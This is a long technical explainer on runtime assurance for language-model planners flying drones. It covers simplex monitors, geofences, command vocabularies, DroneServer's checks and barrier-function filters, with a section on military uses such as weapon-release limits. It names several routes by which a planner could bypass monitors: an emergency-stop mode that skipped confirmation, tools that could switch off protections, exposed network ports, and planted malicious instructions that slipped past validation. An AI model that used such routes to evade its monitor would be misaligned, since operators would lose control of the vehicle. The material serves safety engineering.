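# Runtime assurance for language-model planners on uncrewed vehicles

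## What runtime assurance is and where a language-model planner fits

Runtime assurance is a way of running a machine under an unverified controller, one whose developers cannot show by proof or complete analysis that it will always meet its requirements. The unverified controller controls the machine most of the time. While the system runs, a small trusted component called the monitor checks each command before it reaches the machine. If a command would break a safety property, such as a minimum height above the ground, the monitor changes the command or switches control to a simple, verified backup controller.

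The unverified controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on the field, describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a runtime assurance system installed on the jets less than two years earlier, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

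Researchers now use language models in place of pilots. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) link language models to drones through MAVLink, a message protocol that many drone autopilots accept. In such a system, the model is the planner and turns a mission and reports from the vehicle into high-level commands. The value of runtime assurance for this kind of planner depends largely on how well the monitor's limits contain errors that build up over a long mission, and on which errors pass every check, such as a well-formed command to go after the wrong target.

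### The path of one command

Suppose an operator asks a small quadrotor to photograph the north pier of a bridge, stay below 60 metres and keep off the grounds of the school next door. The planner takes this request, along with the latest position and battery report, as input and issues a command to fly to a given latitude and longitude at a height of 40 metres and a speed of 8 metres per second. A large model may need seconds to produce this command. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 assessment from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found the larger general-purpose models too slow for many fast-paced drone tasks.

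The monitor checks the command before the vehicle acts on it. It compares the command with the envelope, the full set of states and commands that the monitor permits. It checks whether the height is allowed, whether the route crosses a geofence (a boundary that the vehicle must not cross), and whether enough charge will remain to get home. These checks are comparisons between numbers and take a small fraction of a second. The speed matters because the monitor has to repeat them as the vehicle moves, since a route that was safe at take-off may become unsafe when the wind picks up.

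If the command passes, the autopilot, which is the low-level flight software, calculates how far to tilt the craft and how much thrust to apply, typically hundreds of times a second. The motor controllers below it convert thrust into electric current at an even faster rate. The autopilot may correct the vehicle's balance a thousand times between one planner command and the next, so a planner in this position is unlikely to tip the drone over. Its mistakes take the form of bad commands, which a competent autopilot will carry out accurately.

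Hobbs and colleagues describe the trusted part of this path as a single function. It takes in the vehicle's state (position, speed and so on) and the desired command, and returns the command the vehicle receives. That command should be as close to the desired one as safety allows, so a safe command passes through unchanged. When the desired command is unsafe, some designs switch outright to the backup controller, while others use a control barrier function to adjust the command just enough to make it safe.

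Aviation has long used a version of this division. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of an airliner's flight control system. The autopilot is certified to Level A, the highest level for aviation software. The flight guidance system directs the autopilot, but it is so complex that it can reach only Level C. A language model adds another layer above these, with no certification.

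### The simplex architecture

The original design of this kind, the simplex architecture, came out of factory control. It combines an advanced controller, a verified backup and a rule for switching between them. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues wanted to install new control software in a plant without shutting it down, and demonstrated the method on a machine that deposits thin films in chip-making. A companion article, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (1998), traces the technology to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

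Lui Sha, one of its inventors, generalized the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In a doctoral thesis for a committee that Sha chaired, Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha found that building several different versions of a program in the hope that they fail in different ways, a common instinct in reliability engineering, can make reliability better or worse. In Foo's presentation of the article, the important thing is a simple and reliable core that handles the critical functions.

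Sha illustrates this with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting routine and have a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast routine rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item, and they set a timer. When the fast routine finishes, a short check tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or the time runs out, the slow routine sorts the list. The result is always a correctly sorted list, whatever the fast routine does, and Sha notes that the proof would hold even if a human did the fast sorting.

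Control is harder to check than sorting because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha instead treats a command as safe to execute if the simple controller can handle the state it leads to. The system rejects a command that might lead to any other state; "otherwise we give it the benefit of doubt." This weaker check makes the architecture usable on aircraft, but unlike the sorting check, which catches every wrong answer, it catches only commands that might put the vehicle in a state the simple controller can't handle.

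The recoverable set is the set of states from which the backup controller can still keep the vehicle safe. It is smaller than the set of states that break no rule. For example, a quadrotor flying at 10 metres per second towards a geofence 8 metres away has not broken a rule yet, but if it can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop and will cross the geofence. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define safety by forward invariance, which means that a vehicle that starts inside the set never leaves it under the controller in use.

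The vehicle starts in the recoverable set, where the backup controller can keep it safe from any state. The monitor lets a command through only if the vehicle will break no rule before the next check and will still be in the recoverable set at that check. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. This safety argument doesn't depend on the quality of the advanced controller, so nobody has to verify that controller.

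Safety depends instead on the other parts of the system. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) requires verified switching logic as well as a verified backup. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) state that the backup's guarantee holds only under an assumption about the state in which it takes over. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the trusted components, and that those components must run on time. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it is void if the real vehicle differs enough from that model.

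The Boeing 777 uses this design. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing first developed for the 747 and that, by Sha's account, had been in use for more than 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the region that the secondary controller can stabilize while the normal controller is flying it.

### Why nobody verifies the planner itself

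A basic flight controller multiplies a few measured errors by fixed numbers and adds the results. An engineer can combine that rule with the equations of motion and prove that the craft settles at the commanded angle from every starting state in some region.

Language models are hard to verify formally. They have billions of parameters and accept text of almost any content, and because their output usually involves random sampling, the same input can produce different commands on different runs. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) name scale and specification as two obstacles to formal verification of large models. Specification seems to be the deeper obstacle. Someone could prove that a controller holds the commanded tilt to within two degrees, but "choose a sensible next step for this mission" is not a statement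 that can be proved, even with better tools. Zheng and colleagues recommend putting a simplex layer around the model and keeping formal reasoning for the parts whose correctness engineers can specify.

Flight testing alone cannot practically show that a planner meets commercial aviation's safety standards. Hobbs and colleagues cite the commercial threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, which is one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for one aircraft. Few drones have to meet this threshold, but developers replace language models every few months, and each replacement would restart the count. Under runtime assurance, the existing verification of the monitor and backup controller remains valid when the planner is replaced.

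The unpredictable timing of neural networks is a separate problem. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, point out that the software and chips that run these networks are designed for good average speed, so response times vary widely. Their design puts the network in one virtual machine and the trusted monitor and backup controller in another, isolated on the same chip, so that the monitor and controller stay on schedule even if the network is late or an attacker has taken it over. In tests on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, the fallback prevented faults that came from the learned component. However, those networks controlled fast, narrow tasks, which are very different from planning a mission with a language model.

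Hobbs and colleagues also say that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller. If the planner were usually wrong, the backup controller would do most of the flying.

### Errors that build on one another

A planner makes many decisions in one mission, and most of them depend on earlier ones, so the chance or size of failure grows. This is called error compounding. Even if errors were independent, which in practice they often are not, a planner that got each decision right 99% of the time would get fifty in a row right only about 60% of the time.

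Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a 2026 test in which Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, split an indoor drone task into five steps: build a map from video, locate the drone on the map, navigate between rooms, detect a particular person and follow them. AI models had to write the software for each step. The best of 15 models, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the reference software on every step except building the map. On the real drone, errors in the map caused errors in the drone's estimate of its position and then in its route, and it flew into a wall where the model had placed a doorway.

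A monitor with its own distance sensor could have stopped the drone before it hit the wall, but the drone would still have been in the wrong room.

### Safe, successful and right

Physical safety, mission success and the rightness of an order are separate properties, and a result about one may be weak evidence about the others. If the monitor on the bridge flight rejects every command and the quadrotor hovers until its battery runs low and then lands, the flight is safe but produces no photographs. If the quadrotor sends back good pictures and then clips a cable, the mission succeeded but the flight was unsafe. It might also take the pictures by flying low over the school, smoothly and level, because nobody entered the school grounds as a geofence. The vehicle is then unharmed and the task is done, but the order to fly that route was wrong. An armed drone could fail in the same way by making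 a flawless approach to a vehicle that turns out to be an ambulance.

The literature on runtime assurance mostly concerns the first of these outcomes, even where its definitions sound broader. Hobbs and colleagues include mission failure among the unacceptable losses when they define safety in words, but their mathematical definition is a set of conditions of the form φ(x) ≥ 0, where x is the vehicle's state. In their worked example, a wingman must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. The positions of the two aircraft are enough to check that condition, but no measurement of a drone's own position and speed will show whether the truck below it is the right one.

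Platform-level checks cover the vehicle's physical safety, such as collision, altitude and boundary limits. Mission-level checks test whether a command still serves the assigned mission and obeys its restrictions, which requires information that a platform-level monitor usually lacks.

### Why militaries are interested

One military reason for putting general-purpose AI on board drones is that jamming may cut the link to a human operator or data centre at any moment in a contested environment. A drone that depends on that link may then be useless when it is most needed. But the most capable models need more memory and power than a small drone can carry. GovAI expects militaries to run sophisticated autonomy first on remote computers and on a few large, expensive aircraft, while cheap mass-produced drones use simpler autonomy. If current trends hold, it will be at least one to three years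 before models as capable as today's best fit on board most drones. That estimate doesn't address whether the models would be fast and reliable enough in combat, and GovAI found that the large ones had not yet shown reliable performance under variable conditions.

It also expects militaries to field less robust systems anyway, especially for non-lethal work and in places without civilians or friendly forces. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, from August 2026, found that drone autonomy still requires significant involvement from pilots. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose views TechSpot reported, thinks that the United States has to deploy AI in defence to stay competitive, but also that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably. Runtime assurance appeals to people who hold both views. When jamming cuts off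 the human who could have vetoed a command, an onboard monitor can still reject commands that it can recognize as unsafe.

The most prominent government project with "runtime assurance" in its name is SAMURAI (Strategic Advancement of Mutual Runtime Assurance Artificial Intelligence). The United States and Japan signed the arrangement on 22 September 2025, according to the U.S. Air Force's *US, Japan formalize SAMURAI project arrangement to advance AI safety* (2025). It followed a joint project on AI for drones that would fly alongside Japan's next fighter, announced in the U.S. Air Force's *Japan MoD, US DoD sign joint agreement for AI, UAS research*. FlightGlobal describes SAMURAI's technology as a safety application that runs in parallel with the main AI and can switch the aircraft to a trusted fallback mode.

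For SAMURAI, the two governments have signed only a framework for cooperative research, with results "intended to inform" the later pairing of AI-enabled drones with fighters. The U.S. Air Force announcement does not mention language models, and the signing appears to be the only public milestone so far.

Slides from November 2025 by ATLA, the Japanese defence ministry's acquisition and technology agency, describe a monitor that constantly watches the aircraft, disconnects the AI when it threatens flight safety and switches to a recovery function of proven reliability. ATLA's *航空装備研究所における戦闘支援AIの実現に向けた研究の現在* (roughly, "the current state of research towards combat-support AI") schedules design, ground tests and flight tests through 2030. The slides do not name SAMURAI, and the AI in them learns air combat by trial and error in simulation, so it is a different kind of component from a language-model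 planner. The main design conflict they describe is over when the monitor should step in. Stepping in early reliably avoids the ground but keeps interrupting the mission, while stepping in late may not avoid the ground.

Japan's requirements for the AI itself are moving closer to what a language model offers. In August, Japan's Ministry of Defense (2026) issued a call for research proposals, *ＡＩ技術の適用方法の具体化に関する研究に係る説明書*. It asks for drones that can judge and act when they stop receiving instructions from the supervising aircraft or station, and that can explain the basis of their judgments to a pilot.

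## Setting the safety limits and the commands the planner may send

A monitor can reject a command as unsafe only if an engineer has already defined "unsafe" in terms of something the vehicle can measure. To turn an instruction such as "Keep away from the school" into a limit the monitor can check, the engineer has to name the harm (the drone falls on a child), choose a quantity that software can compute (the horizontal distance to the edge of the school grounds), set its permitted range, and add a margin for differences between the real flight and the calculation.

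Setting the margin usually takes the most work. Suppose the bridge quadrotor heads for the school at 8 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2a, or 6.4 metres, to stop. If half a second passes between the measurement and the start of braking, it travels another 4 metres, and its satellite position may be wrong by 3 metres. Braking therefore has to start 13.4 metres from the boundary. At half the speed, the distance is 6.6 metres. A single fixed margin is easier to check, but it has to be large enough for the top speed, so it rules out space that a slow drone could safely use.

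Engineers can set other common limits in the same way. The illustrative figures below are for the bridge quadrotor, except in the last row, which is for an armed drone.

| Limit | Harm | Measured quantity | Permitted range | What the margin covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence | Falling on people at the school | Horizontal distance to the boundary | Outside the school grounds | Braking, delay, position error |
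| Altitude band | Hitting wires below or aircraft above | Height above the take-off point | 15 to 60 m, except during take-off and landing | Sensor drift, gusts |
| Speed | Hitting an obstacle before the drone can stop | Speed over the ground | Up to 9 m/s | Delay, late detection |
| Separation | Mid-air collision | Distance and closing speed to other aircraft | Enough time left to move clear | Late or missing position reports |
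| Energy reserve | Coming down in an unplanned place | Charge left, minus charge needed to get home | Above zero | Headwind, an ageing battery |
| Weapon release | Hitting something outside the approved area or period | Predicted impact point and time | Inside the area and the time window | Wind, aiming error |

The speed limit in the table comes from the obstacle sensor's range. If the sensor detects a cable at 15 metres and the drone should stop at least 2 metres short of it, the drone has 13 metres to cover the delay and braking, which allows about 9 metres per second. A sensor with a longer range would justify a higher limit.

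A separation limit is harder to set because it depends partly on another aircraft's movements. If a light aeroplane and a drone fly towards each other at 50 and 8 metres per second, the gap closes by 58 metres every second. A drone that needs ten seconds to get out of the way must start manoeuvring when the aeroplane is 580 metres away. *Safe Experimentation with LLM-Controlled UAVs* (Harris, 2025) describes a trial of this limit in which a runtime assurance module predicted a conflict with an uncooperative aircraft, steered the drone east and then let it finish its mission. Matthew Harris is a co-founder of SAIF Autonomy, the company that makes the module.

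Designers often set energy limits as fixed percentages of battery charge. DroneServer, the software that Ramos Silva and Burke built to connect language models to drones, sends the vehicle home when 25% of the battery is left and lands it at 10% during missions that the server supervises. These thresholds are simple and work well near home. But a drone that uses 1% of its charge every 100 metres needs 30% to return from three kilometres away, so it can no longer get back when the 25% rule triggers. Subtracting the energy needed for the return trip from the remaining charge avoids this problem, but the calculation relies on a wind estimate that may be wrong.

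An armed drone may also need to respond differently when it reaches the limit. In Nordic Defence Sector's *A dream come true*, the Danish manufacturer Nordic Wing says its Raptor drones destroy themselves in the air if they run low on power, fail critically, cannot acquire a target or lose the radio link for a long time.

A weapon-release limit combines a place with a time, and the place should be checked against where the object will land rather than where the drone is. An object released at a height of 80 metres from a drone flying level at 15 metres per second takes about four seconds to fall and, ignoring air resistance, travels 60 metres forward. A drone 40 metres inside the permitted area could therefore hit something outside it. For the object to land before the time window closes, the drone must also release it about four seconds before the end. The time limit is easy to check if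 the clock is right. In another of SAIF Autonomy's trials, some restricted zones applied only at certain times, and Harris reports that the drone violated none of them.

### Requirements that have no measurable form

"The target is the one the commander meant" can't go into the table because, although the harm is easy to name, no sensor on the drone can measure what the commander had in mind. An engineer can only substitute a measurable condition, such as "within 50 metres of the coordinates in the order" or "an image classifier gives this object a score above 0.9 for truck". Both conditions can hold for the wrong truck, and somebody may have entered the wrong coordinates.

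Ramos Silva and Burke concede that their server can refuse an unsafe command that it can characterize, but cannot guarantee that the commander's intent is carried out. One of their test missions asks the model to find the nearest hospital through Google Maps and fly there. If the server refuses a destination as out of range, the model should look for a closer one. The geofence can rule out a hospital that is too far away, but it can't distinguish the nearest hospital from the second nearest, or from an office building mislabelled as a hospital on the map.

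The substitutes are still useful because they reduce the number of things a drone could hit by mistake, though how much they help depends on what lies inside the boundary. The same release area would contain very little to hit by mistake if drawn around an empty firing range, but a great deal if drawn around a village.

A Swedish test in January 2026 seems to have used a boundary of this kind. Internetua's *Без втручання людей* (2026) (roughly, "without human involvement"), a Ukrainian summary of press coverage, reports that a small drone flying over a snowy range detected several objects, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the mission's parameters and pressed the start button, and a standby pilot did not intervene.

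The evidence for a boundary is thin. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the drone relied on a human-drawn map. Scaleout, which supplied the AI, mentions neither a map nor a boundary in its technical account, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). The sources also differ somewhat on the radio link. Scaleout opens its account with a drone that has no network connection, whereas Internetua reports a continuous connection throughout the exercise, which would have given the standby pilot a way to step in.

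Scaleout's system chose among targets using small image-recognition models and a weighted scoring formula. It had no language model, but its measurements are the kind an engineer would need to set an engagement boundary. Estimates of the target's position from a single camera frame were off by 0.5% to 5%, and averaging over many frames reduced the error to one or two metres. Image processing took about 30 milliseconds, during which a drone at 20 metres per second moves 60 centimetres. An engineer would include these numbers in the boundary's safety margin, but they don't measure whether the highest-scoring vehicle was the right one to hit. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* says that onboard logic makes that choice according to mission requirements, so whoever sets the scoring weights has a large say in what the drone attacks.

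### A small, typed vocabulary

Designers give the planner a fixed list of typed commands because a limit on height is easy to apply to a command with a height argument and very hard to apply to prose. Each command has a name and a set of arguments, and each argument has a type and, ideally, a unit.

*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) uses this approach for a simulated drone. A language model reads the operator's request, the drone's state and a list of detected objects. In one pass, it writes a short passage of reasoning and then an ordered list of commands for the whole plan. For example, a request to take off to 5 metres and then move forward 3 metres becomes takeoff(5) and forward(3). A separate program sends the commands one at a time, and the model runs again only if a command fails.

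The main alternative to a fixed list of commands is to let the model write a program for the drone. Programs are more expressive because they can contain loops and conditions, but checking one requires predicting what it will do when it runs. Uysal and colleagues write that planners that generate code expand the set of possible actions at run time. With a fixed list, an engineer can write a rule for every command before the first flight.

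Checking only the types of a command's arguments catches very few bad commands. DroneServer uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to discover and call outside tools, which lets a tool declare the type of each argument it accepts. Ramos Silva and Burke cite a test of this kind of checking on small embedded devices, with 675 tool calls from five language models. MCP's basic validation stopped none of the 138 attempts to use a capability the caller should not have had, and only 1% of the attempts that came from malicious instructions planted in the model's input. A competing protocol that also declared capabilities and permitted ranges stopped all of the first kind and 78% of the second. An attacker's command can still get through if it is within the permitted range.

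DroneServer has 98 tools, and their descriptions take up about 22,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) in every request. Models chose only 58 of the tools in the scored trials, and three have no test evidence of their own. A mission like the bridge flight could perhaps be flown with a dozen, and each additional tool requires another rule that somebody has to write correctly.

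Ramos Silva and Burke's division of the tools is more persuasive than the number of tools. They gave separate names to commands that measure position from different reference points, because guessing the wrong one is a flight-safety error. They separated clearing a geofence from uploading one so that the server can treat clearing more strictly. They combined 36 camera functions into 6 tools because those functions can do little harm. They also added a tool for waiting, which the underlying drone library lacks. Without it, a model tends to order travel immediately after take-off. Each command is acceptable on its own, but in immediate succession they make the drone fly into the ground before it has gained height.

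Refusals also need a fixed form. When DroneServer rejects a command, it returns the identifier of the rule the command broke and a suggested remedy. A bare error message would not indicate whether the drone had moved, whether the planner should try again or what it should change.

### No other route to the actuators

The checks protect the vehicle only if every command goes through them, so the no-bypass rule requires that the planner have no other route to the actuators, meaning the motors, control surfaces and weapon releases. DroneServer attaches its checks when it registers each tool, so a tool without them can't exist on the server. The language model has no direct connection to the drone. It returns a request for a tool call, a host program passes the request to the server, and the server decides whether to send anything to the autopilot.

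Ordinary network settings can let commands bypass the monitor. Before Ramos Silva and Burke closed off their network, one of their simulated autopilots accepted commands from anywhere on the internet. They also found that Docker, a common tool for packaging software, publishes network ports in a way that bypasses the host computer's firewall. A port could therefore be reachable even when the firewall appeared to block it, and they noticed this only by probing the machine from outside. They then moved everything onto a private network. In September 2026 they scanned all 65,535 TCP ports on each of five machines from the public internet, and none responded. This protects only against connections from outside the private network, so a compromised computer inside it could still bypass the monitor.

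A planner can also bypass a check using only approved commands. DroneServer required confirmation before running the tool that cuts the motors, but its emergency-stop tool had a mode that cut them without confirmation. Ramos Silva and Burke have since fixed this. Rules should group commands by physical effect, so that commands that do the same thing get the same check. Tools that write autopilot settings or open a command shell are especially risky because a planner could use them to switch off a protection. DroneServer puts extra checks on these tools, but for most missions it would be safer to leave them out of the planner's vocabulary.

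The U.S. Air Force makes a related split in its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which it uses for uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The architecture separates mission autonomy from the flight software that keeps the aircraft in the air, mainly so that different companies can supply the two parts and one can be replaced without rebuilding the other. The defined interface between them is also a natural place for a monitor, but the split enforces a no-bypass rule only if the mission software has no other path to the flight controls.

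### One command through DroneServer

Suppose the planner sends DroneServer a command to fly to the north pier at 40 metres. The server first authenticates the caller and checks its record of the vehicle's state. It then assigns the command to a criticality tier, which determines how strictly to treat it. Reading the battery level is read-only, flying to a point is normal, and cutting the motors or the power is always critical. Other commands are critical only in certain circumstances. For example, disarming the motors is routine on the ground, but in the air it makes the drone fall.

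The server next checks whether the caller has permission for this kind of command and whether it has exceeded its rate limit. If the command is critical, the server replies with a single-use confirmation code and a plain-language statement of the consequences, and the caller must repeat the command with the code before it expires. Landing and returning home in an emergency need no code and have no rate limit, so neither check can delay a recovery. In tests, confirmation steps restrained the models less reliably than fixed bounds did.

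Next, DroneServer rejects heights, speeds and coordinates outside their fixed ranges, then compares the destination with its own geofence. Most autopilots also have a geofence, but somebody may have disabled it or the firmware may use different settings for it, so DroneServer keeps a separate one. This geofence is a flat shape on the map, so it can keep the drone off the school grounds, but it can't allow flight over the bridge deck while forbidding flight under it.

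If the planner submits a whole mission, the server checks it against the fence before uploading any of it to the autopilot. This check has to cover the lines between waypoints, because the route between two permitted points on opposite sides of the school can be forbidden. After the upload, the autopilot flies the waypoints while the server monitors the flight. The server sends the drone home if the drone breaches the fence, but the autopilot handles a lost radio link with its own emergency procedure.

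Finally, the server checks preconditions, such as whether the drone is already airborne. If the command passes, the server executes it and records the decision in a log. If the checking code itself fails, the server blocks the command.

All of these comparisons depend on knowing where the vehicle is. When telemetry (the vehicle's status reports) is missing or out of date, DroneServer sorts commands by their effect on the vehicle's energy. It still accepts commands to slow, hold, land or return, but refuses commands to arm, take off or start new movement until the reports resume. This is a sensible default for a quadrotor over open ground, but landing would be a poor choice over water or a crowd, so the always-permitted commands need the same hazard analysis as everything else.

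The checks took so little time that delay is a weak reason to leave out a check on a planner's commands. Across 80,551 calls, the median check time was 0.12 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than 0.21. A typical call from a model took 211 milliseconds round trip on one autopilot and 377 on the other, so the checks added less than a thousandth. Writing the log entry securely took about a millisecond more.

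### Twenty metres above what?

A safety limit is only as reliable as the measurement it is checked against, and Ramos Silva and Burke repeatedly had trouble with height. Drone software measures height in at least three ways: above mean sea level, above the "home" point, or along an axis that points down, where a positive number means below the origin. Five times during development, mixing these up turned an instruction to fly 20 metres above home into a command to fly underground.

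It is easy to confuse height above home with height above sea level. If the take-off field is 150 metres above sea level, a target 20 metres above home is 170 metres above sea level. If the planner passes 20 to a function that expects height above sea level, the target is 130 metres underground. A bounds check that allows anything from 0 to 60 will accept the 20, because it treats the number as height above home while the function treats it as height above sea level.

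In one of the five cases, the reference point had moved. The autopilot measures height from wherever it last armed its motors. If a drone lands on an embankment 30 metres above its original launch point and arms again, "40 metres above home" now means 70 metres above the original launch point, but the command still passes a 60-metre limit. The moving zero caused four defects in DroneServer's safety code, which Ramos Silva and Burke fixed by sending the conversions through a single shared function. The trusted safety code had the same error as the part of the system it was supposed to check. Including the reference point in the argument's type, so that a height above sea level can't be used where a height above home is required, would catch many of these mistakes before take-off.

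### What the planner gets back

In PEACE, the safety layer clamps any requested height to the permitted band, so a request for 80 metres under a 60-metre ceiling becomes 60. If a command would take the drone across the geofence around the take-off point, the layer instead aborts it and returns a structured failure. The planner can then replan a limited number of times, using a fresh report of the drone's state.

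Clamping is easier to justify for heights than for destinations. A photograph from 60 metres is often an acceptable substitute for one from 80, but moving a forbidden destination to the nearest permitted point would send the drone somewhere nobody had asked for. Clamping a height can still be dangerous when later commands depend on the original value. Suppose the planner commands a climb to 80 metres to clear a 70-metre crane, then commands the drone to fly forward. Clamping the climb to 60 metres would satisfy the height limit but send the drone into the crane. PEACE plans the entire mission in advance, so the model would not revise the forward command unless something failed. A system that clamps should at least report the change to the planner and recheck the commands that follow.

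The evidence for PEACE is preliminary. Uysal and colleagues ran 108 prompts in simulation, eight of them designed to violate safety limits, and reported patterns of behaviour but no success rates. They found that rejected actions could cause the whole mission to fail, and that an undetected failure in one step could spread to later steps. Their layer checks only altitude and horizontal position, not speed, separation or energy.

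SAIF Autonomy flew a small drone under a language-model controller, with a runtime assurance module to keep it safe, to find out what to require of each. Harris lists five requirements for the controller and five for the module. The controller should plan around known no-fly zones, altitude limits and corridors, cope with denied commands, issue commands in a formal language, track mission progress, and interpret language in a way that prevents dangerous misunderstandings. Developers should prove that each of the module's recovery actions brings the drone to a safe state for the violation that triggered it. The module should also preserve the mission where possible, avoid rapid switching back and forth, decide within a bounded time, and log each intervention with its reason.

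The planner must be able to cope with a denied command, because it will make no progress if it keeps repeating a forbidden one. DroneServer tries to address this by suggesting remedies, and PEACE by replanning. Telling the planner the limits in advance should also reduce the number of refusals.

Harris reports no violations of the restrictions in any of the four scenarios but gives no flight counts, so the trials are better evidence for the list of requirements than for a failure rate. Some of the requirements are much easier to check than others. An engineer can time a decision or inspect a log, but checking "constrained to prevent dangerous misinterpretations" would first require a measurement that separates a dangerous misreading from a correct one. "The target is the one the commander meant" has the same problem. Even "minimal mission interference" needs a numerical limit. The module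 made many small corrections to keep SAIF Autonomy's drone inside a narrow air corridor, and the requirement does not specify how many are acceptable.

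## Choosing how the monitor intervenes and when

A monitor can stop a drone at a fence by taking control away from the planner, by trimming the planner's command, or by accepting a command only if an escape plan would still work afterwards. The choice affects how often the monitor interrupts the mission and which components engineers have to trust. The names for these methods vary. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses "runtime assurance" only for switching to a backup and "safety filter" for trimming, while Hobbs and colleagues use "runtime assurance" for both.

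A single example is enough to compare the methods. A drone flies straight at a fence at 15 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It starts braking 0.4 seconds after a position measurement, and the measured position may be wrong by 3 metres.

### The last point at which the drone can stop

The monitor has to keep the drone inside the recoverable set. This set is forward invariant under the backup, meaning that if the drone is inside the set when the backup takes over, it stays inside for as long as the backup is in control. The set depends on the backup, because the same position and speed can be safe with one backup and unrecoverable with another. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the largest set in which any controller could keep the vehicle without breaking a rule. The recoverable set is never larger than the kernel and is usually smaller.

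Suppose the backup brakes as hard as the drone can. If D is the measured distance to the fence and v is the speed, the recoverable set contains the states where

D ≥ 0.4v + v²/(2 × 4) + 3.

At 15 metres per second, the drone covers 6 metres during the delay and 28.1 metres while braking. With another 3 metres allowed for position error, the backup has to take over at least 37.1 metres away. At 8 metres per second, that distance falls to 14.2 metres.

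This calculation assumes that the drone holds its speed during the delay. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots with runtime assurance, more cautiously assumes that the unverified controller may issue any possible command until the backup takes over. If the planner could accelerate the drone at 4 metres per second squared for those 0.4 seconds, it would reach 16.6 metres per second, and the takeover distance would rise to 43.8 metres. A separate speed limit of 15 metres per second, enforced below the planner, would bring the distance back to 37.1 metres.

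### Switching to the backup

A simplex monitor compares D with the takeover distance at every check. As long as D is larger, the planner's command passes unchanged. When D falls to 37.1 metres, the backup takes over and brakes at the full 4 metres per second squared until the drone hovers. If the position reading was exact, the drone stops 3 metres short of the fence.

Switching to a backup needs very little computing, and it lets the planner fly at full speed for as long as the drone can still stop. Zheng and colleagues stress that the backup need not match the planner's functions, so one that can only brake and hover may protect a drone whose planner can organize a bridge survey. The drawback is that the switch is sudden, which Hobbs and colleagues say can wear actuators and interrupt onboard equipment. A camera drone would probably also lose its shot.

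The monitor can simulate the backup from the current state and check whether the simulated vehicle reaches a safe resting place, so it doesn't need a formula for the recoverable set. Simulation suits complicated vehicles and changing surroundings, since engineers only have to update the model. But its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go, which makes a quick stop easier to check than a long flight home.

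### Correcting the command with a barrier function

A control barrier function lets the monitor act earlier and more gently. Let u be the drone's acceleration towards the fence, so that a negative u means braking, and let a be the maximum braking of 4 metres per second squared. Define

h = D − 3 − v²/(2a).

This h is the distance left over after position error and full braking. It is positive while the drone can still stop and zero at the last moment when it can. The filter allows h to shrink, but only at a rate in proportion to its size:

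dh/dt ≥ −γh.

The constant γ sets how quickly the drone may use up its remaining room. Since D falls at speed v and v changes at rate u, dh/dt equals −v − vu/a. Putting this into the inequality and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

If the planner commands an acceleration below this limit, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter reduces it to the limit, which is the smallest change that satisfies the inequality.

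At 60 metres from the fence, h is 28.9 metres. With γ = 0.5 per second, the acceleration limit is 4 × (0.5 × 28.9/15 − 1), or about −0.15 metres per second squared. The filter therefore starts braking gently at least 23 metres before the switch would act. If the planner keeps commanding full speed, after two seconds the drone is about 32 metres from the fence, flying at 12 metres per second and braking at a little over 2 metres per second squared. When h reaches zero, the limit is −a, so the filter never requires more braking than the drone can produce.

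A larger γ delays the correction and makes it sharper. At 15 metres per second, the filter first acts at 61.1 metres with γ = 0.5 and at 38.6 metres with γ = 2.

This version of the filter ignores the 0.4-second delay, so its guarantee does not hold for the drone in the example. A rough fix is to subtract another 0.4v from h, which raises the braking at 60 metres to about 0.86 metres per second squared. It is better to predict the drone's state at the moment the command will take effect and apply the filter to that predicted state.

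The braking term in h also makes its rate of change depend on u. If h were just D − 3, its rate of change would be −v, and the filter would have nothing to adjust. Multirotors have a harder version of this problem because they have to tilt before they can accelerate sideways. Llanes, Abate and Coogan, in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* (2022), show that for a drone hovering level, even the second derivative of a barrier based on sideways position doesn't depend on the command. Their filter instead simulates a backup controller from the current state, with an allowance for disturbances, and restricts the command so that the backup could always bring the drone into a known safe region. The backup may never fly the drone, because the filter simulates it only to show that an escape exists.

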